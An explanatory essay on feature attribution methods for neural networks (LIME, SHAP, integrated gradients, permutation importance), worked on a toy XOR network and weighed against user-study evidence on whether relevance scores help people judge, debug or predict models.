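# Why variable importance methods give only local, relevance-level explanations of neural networks

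## What variable importance methods compute

A variable importance method gives each variable in a predictive model a relevance score, a number for how much that variable contributed to the model's output or accuracy. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the method might show that one applicant's existing debts raised the predicted risk by twelve percentage points while her long employment lowered it by five. Many researchers prefer the name attribution methods, because they attribute an output to the input variables. They are mainly used on deep neural networks, which compute their outputs through millions of multiplications that nobody can usefully read one at a time.

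*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) sorts explanation methods by scope and applicability. A local explanation covers a model's output for one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behavior across all possible inputs. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, while a model-specific method depends on how the model is built. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known variable importance methods, are local and, in their basic forms, model-agnostic.

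Attribution is narrower than explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of these methods, defines attribution as the problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from each variable. It uses "explanation" to also cover examples, rules, concepts and counterfactuals, and reserves "interpretability" for the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model from its structure alone. People disagree about how far attribution scores explain a network. The disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what the methods calculate, and the easiest way to find out is to run them on a network whose rule is already known.

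### Network A

A feedforward neural network is a chain of functions called layers. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, the prediction is $f(x) = f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$, where each layer $f_i$ turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer is the output layer and the others are hidden layers. A unit is one number in a layer's output, so a hidden unit is one intermediate result in computing the prediction.

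A typical hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max\{0, z\}$, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, any number of stacked layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

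Network A has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Its hidden layer is a standard teaching example. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2017) reproduces it from the deep learning textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. For inputs of 0 or 1, the layer behaves as follows.

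| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second is positive only when both are on, and the output layer subtracts it twice, which cancels the count in that case. So the network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is on and is about the simplest rule that needs a hidden layer. As Kang points out in *deep feedforward networks*, no weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can compute XOR, because whether turning on $x_1$ raises or lowers the output depends on $x_2$. That dependence makes XOR an awkward case for methods that assign one number to each variable.

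### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A function that is highly curved overall may be nearly straight in a small neighbourhood, so LIME fits a simple model around one input and reports that model's coefficients as the scores. The procedure has four steps.

1. Describe the input $x$ as a list $x'$ of on/off components that a person can recognise. For text these are words, present or absent. For images they are patches of similar pixels, shown or greyed out.
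2. Switch off random subsets of the components and run the model $f$ on each altered input $z$, recording its output.
3. Weight every altered input by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs, allowing at most $K$ nonzero coefficients.

In symbols, LIME returns

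$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is the class of simple models on offer, $z'$ is the on/off description of $z$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. An exact search for the best $K$ components takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick $K$ of them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then estimate the weights by least squares.

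None of this requires looking inside $f$. The linear model is meant to match the network near $x$, a property called local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a variable can be important globally but not locally, or the reverse. They also note that the chosen components limit what LIME can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of visible and greyed-out patches can capture its behaviour.

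On network A there are only four inputs to sample, so the fit has an exact answer. Take the input (1,1), and suppose that the weight shrinks by a factor $r$ for each variable that differs from it. LIME's exponential kernel does precisely this when $D$ is ordinary straight-line distance, with $r = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$. The four weights are then 1, $r$, $r$ and $r^2$, and weighted least squares gives both variables the same slope:

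$$\text{slope} = -\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

With equal weights ($r = 1$), the slope is zero for both variables and the fitted model predicts ½ everywhere. Only the weights made the fit local, so equal weights give the same result at all four inputs. If each difference from the input halves the weight, the slopes are −⅓. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards the input, they approach −1, because turning off either variable alone would raise the output from 0 to 1. The score therefore varies from 0 to −1 with the kernel width, even though the network and the input stay the same.

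This sensitivity also occurs outside the toy example. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which cuts each variable's range into boxes (quartiles, by default), samples new points across the boxes, and records for each variable whether the new point fell in the same box as the original. They proved that when the model is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives. But they also found that a poor choice of bandwidth can make an important variable disappear from the explanation. A very wide bandwidth amounts to fitting a straight line to the entire model, while a very narrow one leaves only points indistinguishable from the original, so the fit becomes a constant. The coefficients also vary between runs, because each run draws a new sample.

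### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value predates machine learning by decades. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the players are the variables and the proceeds are the output. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ variables, and let $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the variables in the set $S$ are present. Variable $i$ then receives

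$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, or how much the output changes when $i$ is added to the variables in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. So the Shapley value of $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all orderings of the variables.

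Here, an "absent" variable is one set to 0. At the input (1,0), adding $x_1$ raises network A's output from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second. Adding $x_2$ changes nothing because its value is already 0, so the scores are (1, 0). At (1,1), the first variable added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each variable is first in one ordering and second in the other, so its contributions of +1 and −1 average to 0, and the scores are (0, 0).

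At (1,1), the network depends on both variables as strongly as it does anywhere, but each scores zero because two full-size effects cancel. A variable that the network never uses also scores zero, because one of the conditions that define the Shapley value requires it.

The appeal of the formula lies in a uniqueness theorem. Shapley showed that it is the only rule satisfying four conditions:

- the scores add up to the total;
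- interchangeable players score the same;
- a player who never changes the total scores zero;
- when two games are added together, so are the scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this result to bear on the attribution methods of their day. They observed that six of them, LIME included, explain an output with a model of the same form,

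$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

in which each $z'_i$ is 1 or 0 according to whether component $i$ is present, and $M$ is the number of components. They called such methods additive. Then they set down three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and the starting value $\phi_0$ to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires a component that is absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a component's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other components are doing, its score does not fall. Once it is settled what the model outputs for each set of present components, only the Shapley values have the additive form and satisfy all three.

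LIME with its usual weights does not. In the fit to network A at (1,1) with weights that halve, the linear model predicts 2/9 at that very input, where the network outputs 0, so local accuracy fails. Lundberg and Lee showed that a change of weights repairs this. Their Kernel SHAP runs the LIME regression without the complexity penalty and with the weights

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

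where $|z'|$ is the number of components present. The weight is infinite when all the components are present or all are absent, which forces the fit to pass exactly through those two cases. On network A at (1,1) the fit must therefore equal 0 at both (0,0) and (1,1). The two mixed inputs pull equally on the two coefficients, and both settle at zero, which is the Shapley answer again. LIME and Kernel SHAP work here from the same four outputs and differ only in how they weight them.

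SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for the Shapley values obtained when $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the variables in $S$. Exact computation is slow because $d$ variables have $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty variables. With more variables, software estimates the scores from a sample of orderings or subsets, or uses the structure of a known type of model. For ensembles of decision trees, one such shortcut gives exact values in reasonable time.

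### What it means for a variable to be absent

Most models cannot run with an input value missing. Network A needs two numbers, so a method that wants the output "without $x_2$" has to replace $x_2$ with something. The replacement is called the baseline, and it may be a single reference input or a distribution of them. It is often a black image for image models and an embedding vector of zeros for text models, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

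The scores are defined relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the scores. Here are the Shapley values for network A under three baselines. In the last row, absent variables take values from all four inputs, each equally likely.

| Baseline | Scores at (1,0) | Scores at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1,1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Uniform over the four inputs | (0.25, 0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) |

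Each pair holds one score per variable, for one input, relative to one baseline. In the middle column, the network, input and output stay the same, but the credit goes entirely to $x_1$ in the first row, entirely to $x_2$ in the second, and equally to both in the third. All three rows are correct. The output is 1 because $x_1$ is on, compared with everything being off, and because $x_2$ is off, compared with everything being on. The uniform baseline starts from the average output of ½. Learning the first variable, whichever it is, leaves the average at ½, and learning the second moves it up to 1 at (1,0) or down to 0 at (1,1). The method splits this gain or loss of ½ equally between the two variables.

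When the variables are correlated, scores computed with a baseline distribution also depend on how the absent variables are drawn. The marginal, or interventional, version draws them without regard to the values of the present variables. The conditional version draws them from cases that match those values. The two versions agree when the variables are independent. Suppose instead that network A never receives the input (0,1) and receives the other three inputs equally often. At (1,1), the marginal version gives scores of (0, −1/3) and the conditional version gives (1/12, −5/12). Both pairs sum to −1/3, the output of 0 minus the average output of 1/3, but they divide it differently between the variables. The marginal version also has to run the network on (0,1), an input that never occurs in this example.

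Researchers have not settled whether the marginal or the conditional version is right. Sarpong and Commey report that one group recommends the marginal version for nearly all purposes because conditioning confuses association with causation. Another group, working on risk management, prefers the conditional version because the marginal one tests the model on implausible inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, but to make it computable they assume the variables are independent, which in practice yields the marginal version. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP value" alone which version was calculated. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they want researchers to state the choices behind the scores they publish.

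### Gradients and integrated gradients

If a model's output is smooth enough, its gradient gives a score that takes much less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one variable moves slightly, and computing it for a network takes a single backward pass through the layers. On network A at (1,1), the gradient is −1 for each variable, which is also the value LIME approaches as its neighbourhood shrinks. At (1,0), the gradient is undefined because the second hidden unit is exactly at the bend of its ReLU. Raising or lowering $x_1$ a little from that point lowers the output.

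Gradients have a worse problem than the occasional bend. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only variable in the network gets no credit for an output that it alone determined. They propose instead to add up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

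$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients produces scores that always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called completeness and corresponds to local accuracy in SHAP. Software approximates the method's integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

For network A with baseline (0,0), the path to (1,1) runs along the diagonal. The gradient with respect to each variable is +1 over the first half and −1 over the second, where the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, so the halves cancel and the scores are (0, 0). Along the path to (1,0) only $x_1$ changes, and the scores are (1, 0). Both results match the Shapley values for the same baseline, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1,3) with baseline (0,0). Integrated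 gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller variable all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each variable ½. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

They had also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a similar set of conditions, just as Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies his. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then established uniqueness under four different sets of conditions, each within a specified class of methods. These theorems constrain how to divide an output once a baseline is chosen, but they don't determine which baseline to choose.

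The method is partly model-agnostic and partly model-specific. It needs the model's derivatives, which someone with access only to inputs and outputs does not have, but its scores depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement, so two networks that give the same output for every possible input must receive the same scores, however different their hidden layers.

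### Permutation importance

Permutation importance concerns accuracy over a data set, where the methods above concern a single output. It takes a set of examples with known correct answers and measures the model's error. Then it shuffles the values of one variable among the examples, leaving everything else alone, and measures the error again. The score is the increase:

$$I_j = \mathrm{error}(f \text{ with variable } j \text{ shuffled}) - \mathrm{error}(f).$$

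Shuffling a variable's values breaks their link to the correct answers while preserving their distribution. Analysts usually repeat the shuffling several times and average the results. The method is model-agnostic, and it is global in the sense that it gives each variable one score for the whole data set.

Network A makes no errors on its four inputs when XOR is the correct answer. Shuffling $x_1$ gives each example an even chance of receiving the wrong value, and with XOR one wrong value always flips the output. The expected error rate rises from 0 to ½, so this method gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and, by symmetry, $x_2$ the same score. LIME with equal weights, applied to the same four outputs, scores both variables at zero. The scores differ because LIME fits a straight line, whose slope averages the cases in which $x_1$ raises the output with those in which it lowers it, while the error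 rate counts wrong outputs in both cases.

However, the pair (0.5, 0.5) doesn't show whether each variable raises or lowers the output, or that the variables interact. A network that output 1 when both inputs were equal would get the same scores if its error were measured against the correct answers for that task. Shuffling also creates combinations that may never occur in real data, which is another form of the problem with absent variables. Another global score applies the Shapley formula to a model's error instead of its output, and a common shortcut is to average local scores over many inputs.

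### Scores on hidden units

Nothing in the Shapley formula requires the players to be inputs. Sarpong and Commey mention a method that treats individual neurons or image filters as the players, and another, conductance, that adapts integrated gradients to a hidden unit $h$ by following the part of the output change that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_h = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

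with both derivatives taken along the straight path from baseline to input. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, just as the input scores do.

In network A the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so each unit's score is its change in activation times its output weight. From (0,0) to (1,1), $h_1$ rises from 0 to 2 with weight 1 and $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1 with weight −2, so their scores are 2 and −2. From (0,0) to (1,0), the scores are 1 and 0. The input scores at (1,1) were both 0, but the hidden scores include two large contributions that cancel.

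Computing these numbers requires reading $h_1$ and $h_2$ and knowing how the output depends on them, which is impossible for a model available only through its inputs and outputs. Hidden-unit scores are therefore not strictly model-agnostic, although they use the same arithmetic as the model-agnostic methods. They are also specific to this network. Another network could compute XOR with quite different hidden units, and nothing in it would correspond to the 2 and the −2.

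## The case that local relevance is enough for the people who use it

Most people who want an explanation of a network's output are asking about one decision and have no interest in the network's hidden units. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which entries on her form counted against her, whether they are correct, and what she could change before applying again. A doctor looking at a prediction for one patient wants to know whether it rests on something medically sensible. A developer who sees a strange output wants to know where to start looking. Defenders of local methods hold that a short list of relevant inputs answers these questions.

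Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, is mostly critical of these methods, but he notes that local explanations are often desirable for legal and regulatory reasons, since the harm to a person often comes from an individual prediction. Because LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic, a bank that replaces its decision trees with a neural network can also keep issuing the same kind of report, and staff who have learned to read Shapley values don't have to learn a new method.

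A local explanation can be useful even when the network's output is wrong. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top label for a photograph of an acoustic guitar, with a probability of 0.32. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on the photograph, and it identified the fretboard as the reason. They think this should raise a user's trust in the classifier, because the mistake is reasonable.

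All of this assumes that the list is true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends local methods on philosophical grounds, and he accepts that a lender owes a refused applicant its real reasons, in a form she can understand. If the bank tells her that her income was too low, low income should be what drove the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the real reasons, using models simple enough for the answer to be known. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The philosophical dispute begins with deep networks, where nobody has a known answer to check the explanation against.

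### Whether a simplified model can explain

Because LIME's scores come from a much simpler model than the network, some critics conclude that they are only a rationalisation, like a plausible reason that a person makes up after acting. Babic and colleagues (2021), whom Fleisher quotes, call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" and say that it leaves people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates their objection as an argument with three premises:

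1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It does not reproduce the network's outputs perfectly either.
3. A model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding of the network.

He grants the first two premises. A simple model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, so the method always involves some mismatch. He rejects the third premise because scientists constantly gain understanding from models with the same two defects.

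His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law falsely assumes that gas molecules don't interact. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the interactions and is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something about gases. A more extreme example is the game-theoretic model biologists use to explain how vampire bats could have evolved to regurgitate blood for bats that have not fed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is not true of any bat population. These false assumptions remove other influences, which makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

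Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher adopts an account, drawn mainly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, on which a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the information it contains about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when someone intervenes on another, and it may have exceptions. He then argues that LIME's falsehoods do three jobs that idealisations do in science:

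- They simplify. A person with enough time could compute LIME's linear equation with pen and paper.
- They flag what makes no important difference. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interaction to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of an image that hardly affected the label.
- They focus attention on the pattern that someone cares about. LIME ignores large changes to the input, and a loan applicant gets more from learning that a slightly higher income would help than from learning what would follow if her whole borrowing history were different.

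This seems enough to defeat the objection in its general form, because if a false model could never explain, most of science would fail to explain too. But the argument doesn't establish that any particular LIME report is a good idealisation, and Fleisher doesn't claim that it does. He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP may name different variables as most important for the same decision, that an adversary can fool some of the methods, and that successful uses may currently be rare. Simplifying, flagging and focusing count in a model's favour only if the model also predicts well.

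Whether an idealisation is adequate depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose that network A decides on loan applications, that $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether the applicant already has a car loan and a student loan, and that an output of 1 means approval. The network approves only applicants with exactly one of the two loans, so an applicant with both gets an output of 0. LIME, with weights that halve for each input that differs from the applicant's, gives each loan a score of −⅓, so the applicant's report lists both loans as counting against her.

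If she asks about paying off the car loan, the report gives the right direction: the linear model's prediction rises from 2/9 to 5/9, and the network's output rises from 0 to 1. If she asks about paying off both loans, the linear model predicts 8/9, its highest value anywhere, but the network's output returns to 0 and she is refused again. Using the scores to flag which loans mattered can also mislead. Equal-weight LIME and the Shapley value with baseline (0,0) both give zero scores, so someone using either would conclude that neither loan mattered, although paying off either one would have reversed the decision.

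The comparison with the gas law is weakest here, because physicists know the conditions under which the gas law fails, as Fleisher notes, whereas a list of scores doesn't include such conditions. Reporting how well the linear model fits would partly remedy this. In this example, the model accounts for only a fifth of the weighted variation in the network's outputs, so anyone who saw that figure would know to be wary of the scores. When the fit is good, the idealisation can show which inputs would tip this decision if they changed slightly, but it can't be relied on for large or combined changes, or for the next applicant.

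The philosophical argument doesn't settle whether people get what they need from these scores. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether they are judging a single decision, trying to spot a flaw in a model or predicting what the model will do next.

### Judging a single decision

A doctor or loan officer who is given a prediction and an explanation has to decide whether to rely on the prediction. *HIVE* (2021) measured how well people do this with image classifiers, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most knew little about machine learning. One of the methods tested was Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to produce a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to a label.

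In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM explanations of a bird species classifier, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

In the second task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same picture, one for each possible label, and had to choose the correct label with the names hidden. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the bird classifier's own prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When asked instead which label the classifier had chosen, they succeeded in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. The heatmaps evidently carried information about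 which label the classifier had chosen, but almost none about whether that label was correct.

That split matters for the first position. A relevance score is meant to explain why the model produced its output, but a doctor may know the true reason and still need her own knowledge to tell whether the output is right. Most of these participants presumably knew little about birds, and *HIVE* includes the caveat that a better test would use experts in a real application.

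The study also had no comparison group without explanations. Because the label names were hidden, such a group could only have guessed, so the researchers compared performance with chance. The study therefore can't show that the heatmaps caused the misplaced belief. Galinkin cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which seeing an explanation raised some users' trust in a model even when the explanation was incorrect. He also cites Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists misuse tools such as SHAP and rely on them too much, so expertise in machine learning doesn't reliably protect people from these mistakes.

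More elaborate explanations did not solve the problem. *HIVE* also tested three models with built-in explanations, two of which explain a label by showing similar patches from training images. Participants accepted between 53.6% and 62.8% of these models' incorrect bird predictions. They still liked having explanations, and would switch to a model without any only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

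People do better when the task is only to name the factor behind a decision. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a system that advised on insulin doses. Some participants received a rule for each decision, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if alcohol intake had been one unit or less. Others received two contrasting cases with the most relevant variable highlighted, and a comparison group received no explanation. Participants given the rule were significantly better than the comparison group at identifying the factor that had mattered, but those given the cases were not, even though that factor was highlighted. The rule also gave a direction and, unlike a bare relevance score, a threshold.

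### Spotting a flaw

The strongest evidence for relevance scores comes from cases where a model has learned something silly and the user can recognise it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, largely by relying on email headers and authors' names, but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of these accidental clues, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

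The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six documents with at most six words highlighted in each, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They ran four versions with 100 people in each, varying the explanation method and how they selected the documents. People were good at finding the better classifier in every version. They chose correctly more often with LIME than with a cruder method that removes influential words until the label changes. However, no group made the choice without explanations, so we don't know how much the explanations helped.

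In a follow-up, workers who knew nothing about feature engineering looked at LIME's output for the worse classifier and marked words for removal. Ten people took part in the first round, and after three rounds, each with new workers and retrained classifiers, there were 250 versions of the classifier. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and each classifier took about eleven minutes of human work. The workers never saw the web pages, so they can't have tuned their choices to that data. They only had to know that a stray piece of header text has nothing to do with religion.

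The best-known example in this literature is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and asked whether the students trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered again.

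| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment was an easy test of the explanations. It had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again is itself a hint. Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow before they saw the explanations. Snow behind a wolf is also easier to see and name than most flaws in deployed models.

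Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the experiment missing from the husky study. They considered an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. To recreate this situation, they trained networks to depend on a planted cue (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) and confirmed the dependence by adding the cue to clean images and checking that the predicted label changed. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues.

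One group saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Another saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a label depends on a concept chosen by the user. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
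|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had not heard about spurious cues, and Adebayo and colleagues mark that condition as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and they conclude that none of the uninformed groups clearly rejected the flawed model. Among people who knew what to look for, only those given TCAV rejected it.

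Their measurements of the heatmaps suggest why. On X-rays of children's hands with a planted tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity index on which they treat values above 0.75 as high. Four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the tag did show up, but all of them struggled with the blurred background. The tag also showed up for sound networks that ignored it. Heatmaps of tagged X-rays from these networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, and those in the dog-breed task scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A user therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the network depends on it.

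Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend that users who want to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue compute scores for inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the label it is supposed to trigger. Users must already suspect the cue to do this. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on that task. Even if some methods do provide the information, the user study shows that people may fail to extract it.

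The evidence favours relevance scores for flaws that a user suspects and can see, though less strongly than the husky example suggests. The evidence is mostly negative for flaws that nobody has thought of.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

A person who understands a model's rule should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk. In each of three training sessions, a participant saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images. One group trained with no explanations. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention. The other six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method. Nobody saw explanations during the tests,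 so participants had to apply what they had learned in training.

The researchers tried this on three problems, with about 240 participants in each analysis. The first used a biased husky and wolf classifier that misclassified half of the images, so that recognizing the animals would not help participants predict its output. After the last session, people who had trained without explanations predicted the output correctly 62.9% of the time, and people who had trained with Grad-CAM did so 84.1% of the time. SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, also gave significant improvements. The unrelated heatmaps gave no significant improvement. This study is better evidence than the original husky study because it has proper comparison groups and measures what people could do instead of what they said they trusted.

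The second task was to distinguish leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. People trained without explanations reached 78.6% accuracy. Three explanation methods improved significantly on this baseline over the sessions, with SmoothGrad reaching 86.3% by the end. Oddly, the plain gradient was among the best methods here, although it had given no significant benefit on the huskies.

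The third problem used a standard ImageNet classifier and two kinds of fox it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. None of the six methods helped. Accuracy after the last session was 58.8% without explanations and ranged from 54.1% to 62.6% with them.

Colin and colleagues looked for the reason the heatmaps failed on the foxes and found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are. That was enough for the huskies, because "the snow, not the animal" is a rule about where to look. With two foxes, the heatmap may highlight the ears in both cases without showing whether pointed or broad ears favour the red fox. Neither complexity nor a standard measure of faithfulness to the model explained the failure, and on the other two problems the methods with the highest faithfulness scores were,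 if anything, among the less useful. The link with similarity rests on only three problems, so it is best taken as a plausible hypothesis, but it fits the other results well. Snow and email headers are both cues that a person can name as soon as someone points to them.

Rules seem to help more with prediction, though not all of them do. Buijsman cites two earlier studies, by Lim and colleagues (2009) and by Lim and Dey (2013), in which users given a system's decision rules predicted its behaviour most accurately. But in the insulin experiment, the rules that had helped people name the decisive factor did not help them predict the system's advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered a single decision.

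An experiment that Galinkin describes is harder to reconcile with the first position, because the task concerns individual inputs. Arora and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier built on the language model BERT became less confident in its label, without changing how a human reader would judge the review. This resembles the refused applicant's question about what to change. LIME and integrated gradients did not help participants lower the model's confidence. A global explanation did help, in the form of a single linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions across all the reviews.

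The attribution experiments described here date from 2016 to 2022 and used classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. They are therefore weak evidence about how well people would use relevance scores for a current language model that writes pages of text, though there is no obvious reason to expect those scores to be easier to use.

A defender of local methods can reply that they were never meant to support prediction. The applicant asked about her own loan, so it is unfair to fault the answer for not covering other people's. That would be a good reply if users drew conclusions only about the case being explained, but they don't seem to. Buijsman reports that Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people a collection of local Shapley explanations and found that they generalised from these to a view of how the model works, which was typically wrong.

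## The case that relevance leaves the network unexplained

Critics of relevance scores think that people who misjudge a model after seeing a collection of Shapley scores would do little better if they read more carefully, because the scores lack the information needed to generalise correctly. Three separate arguments support this conclusion, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

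### Explanations as answers to "what if?"

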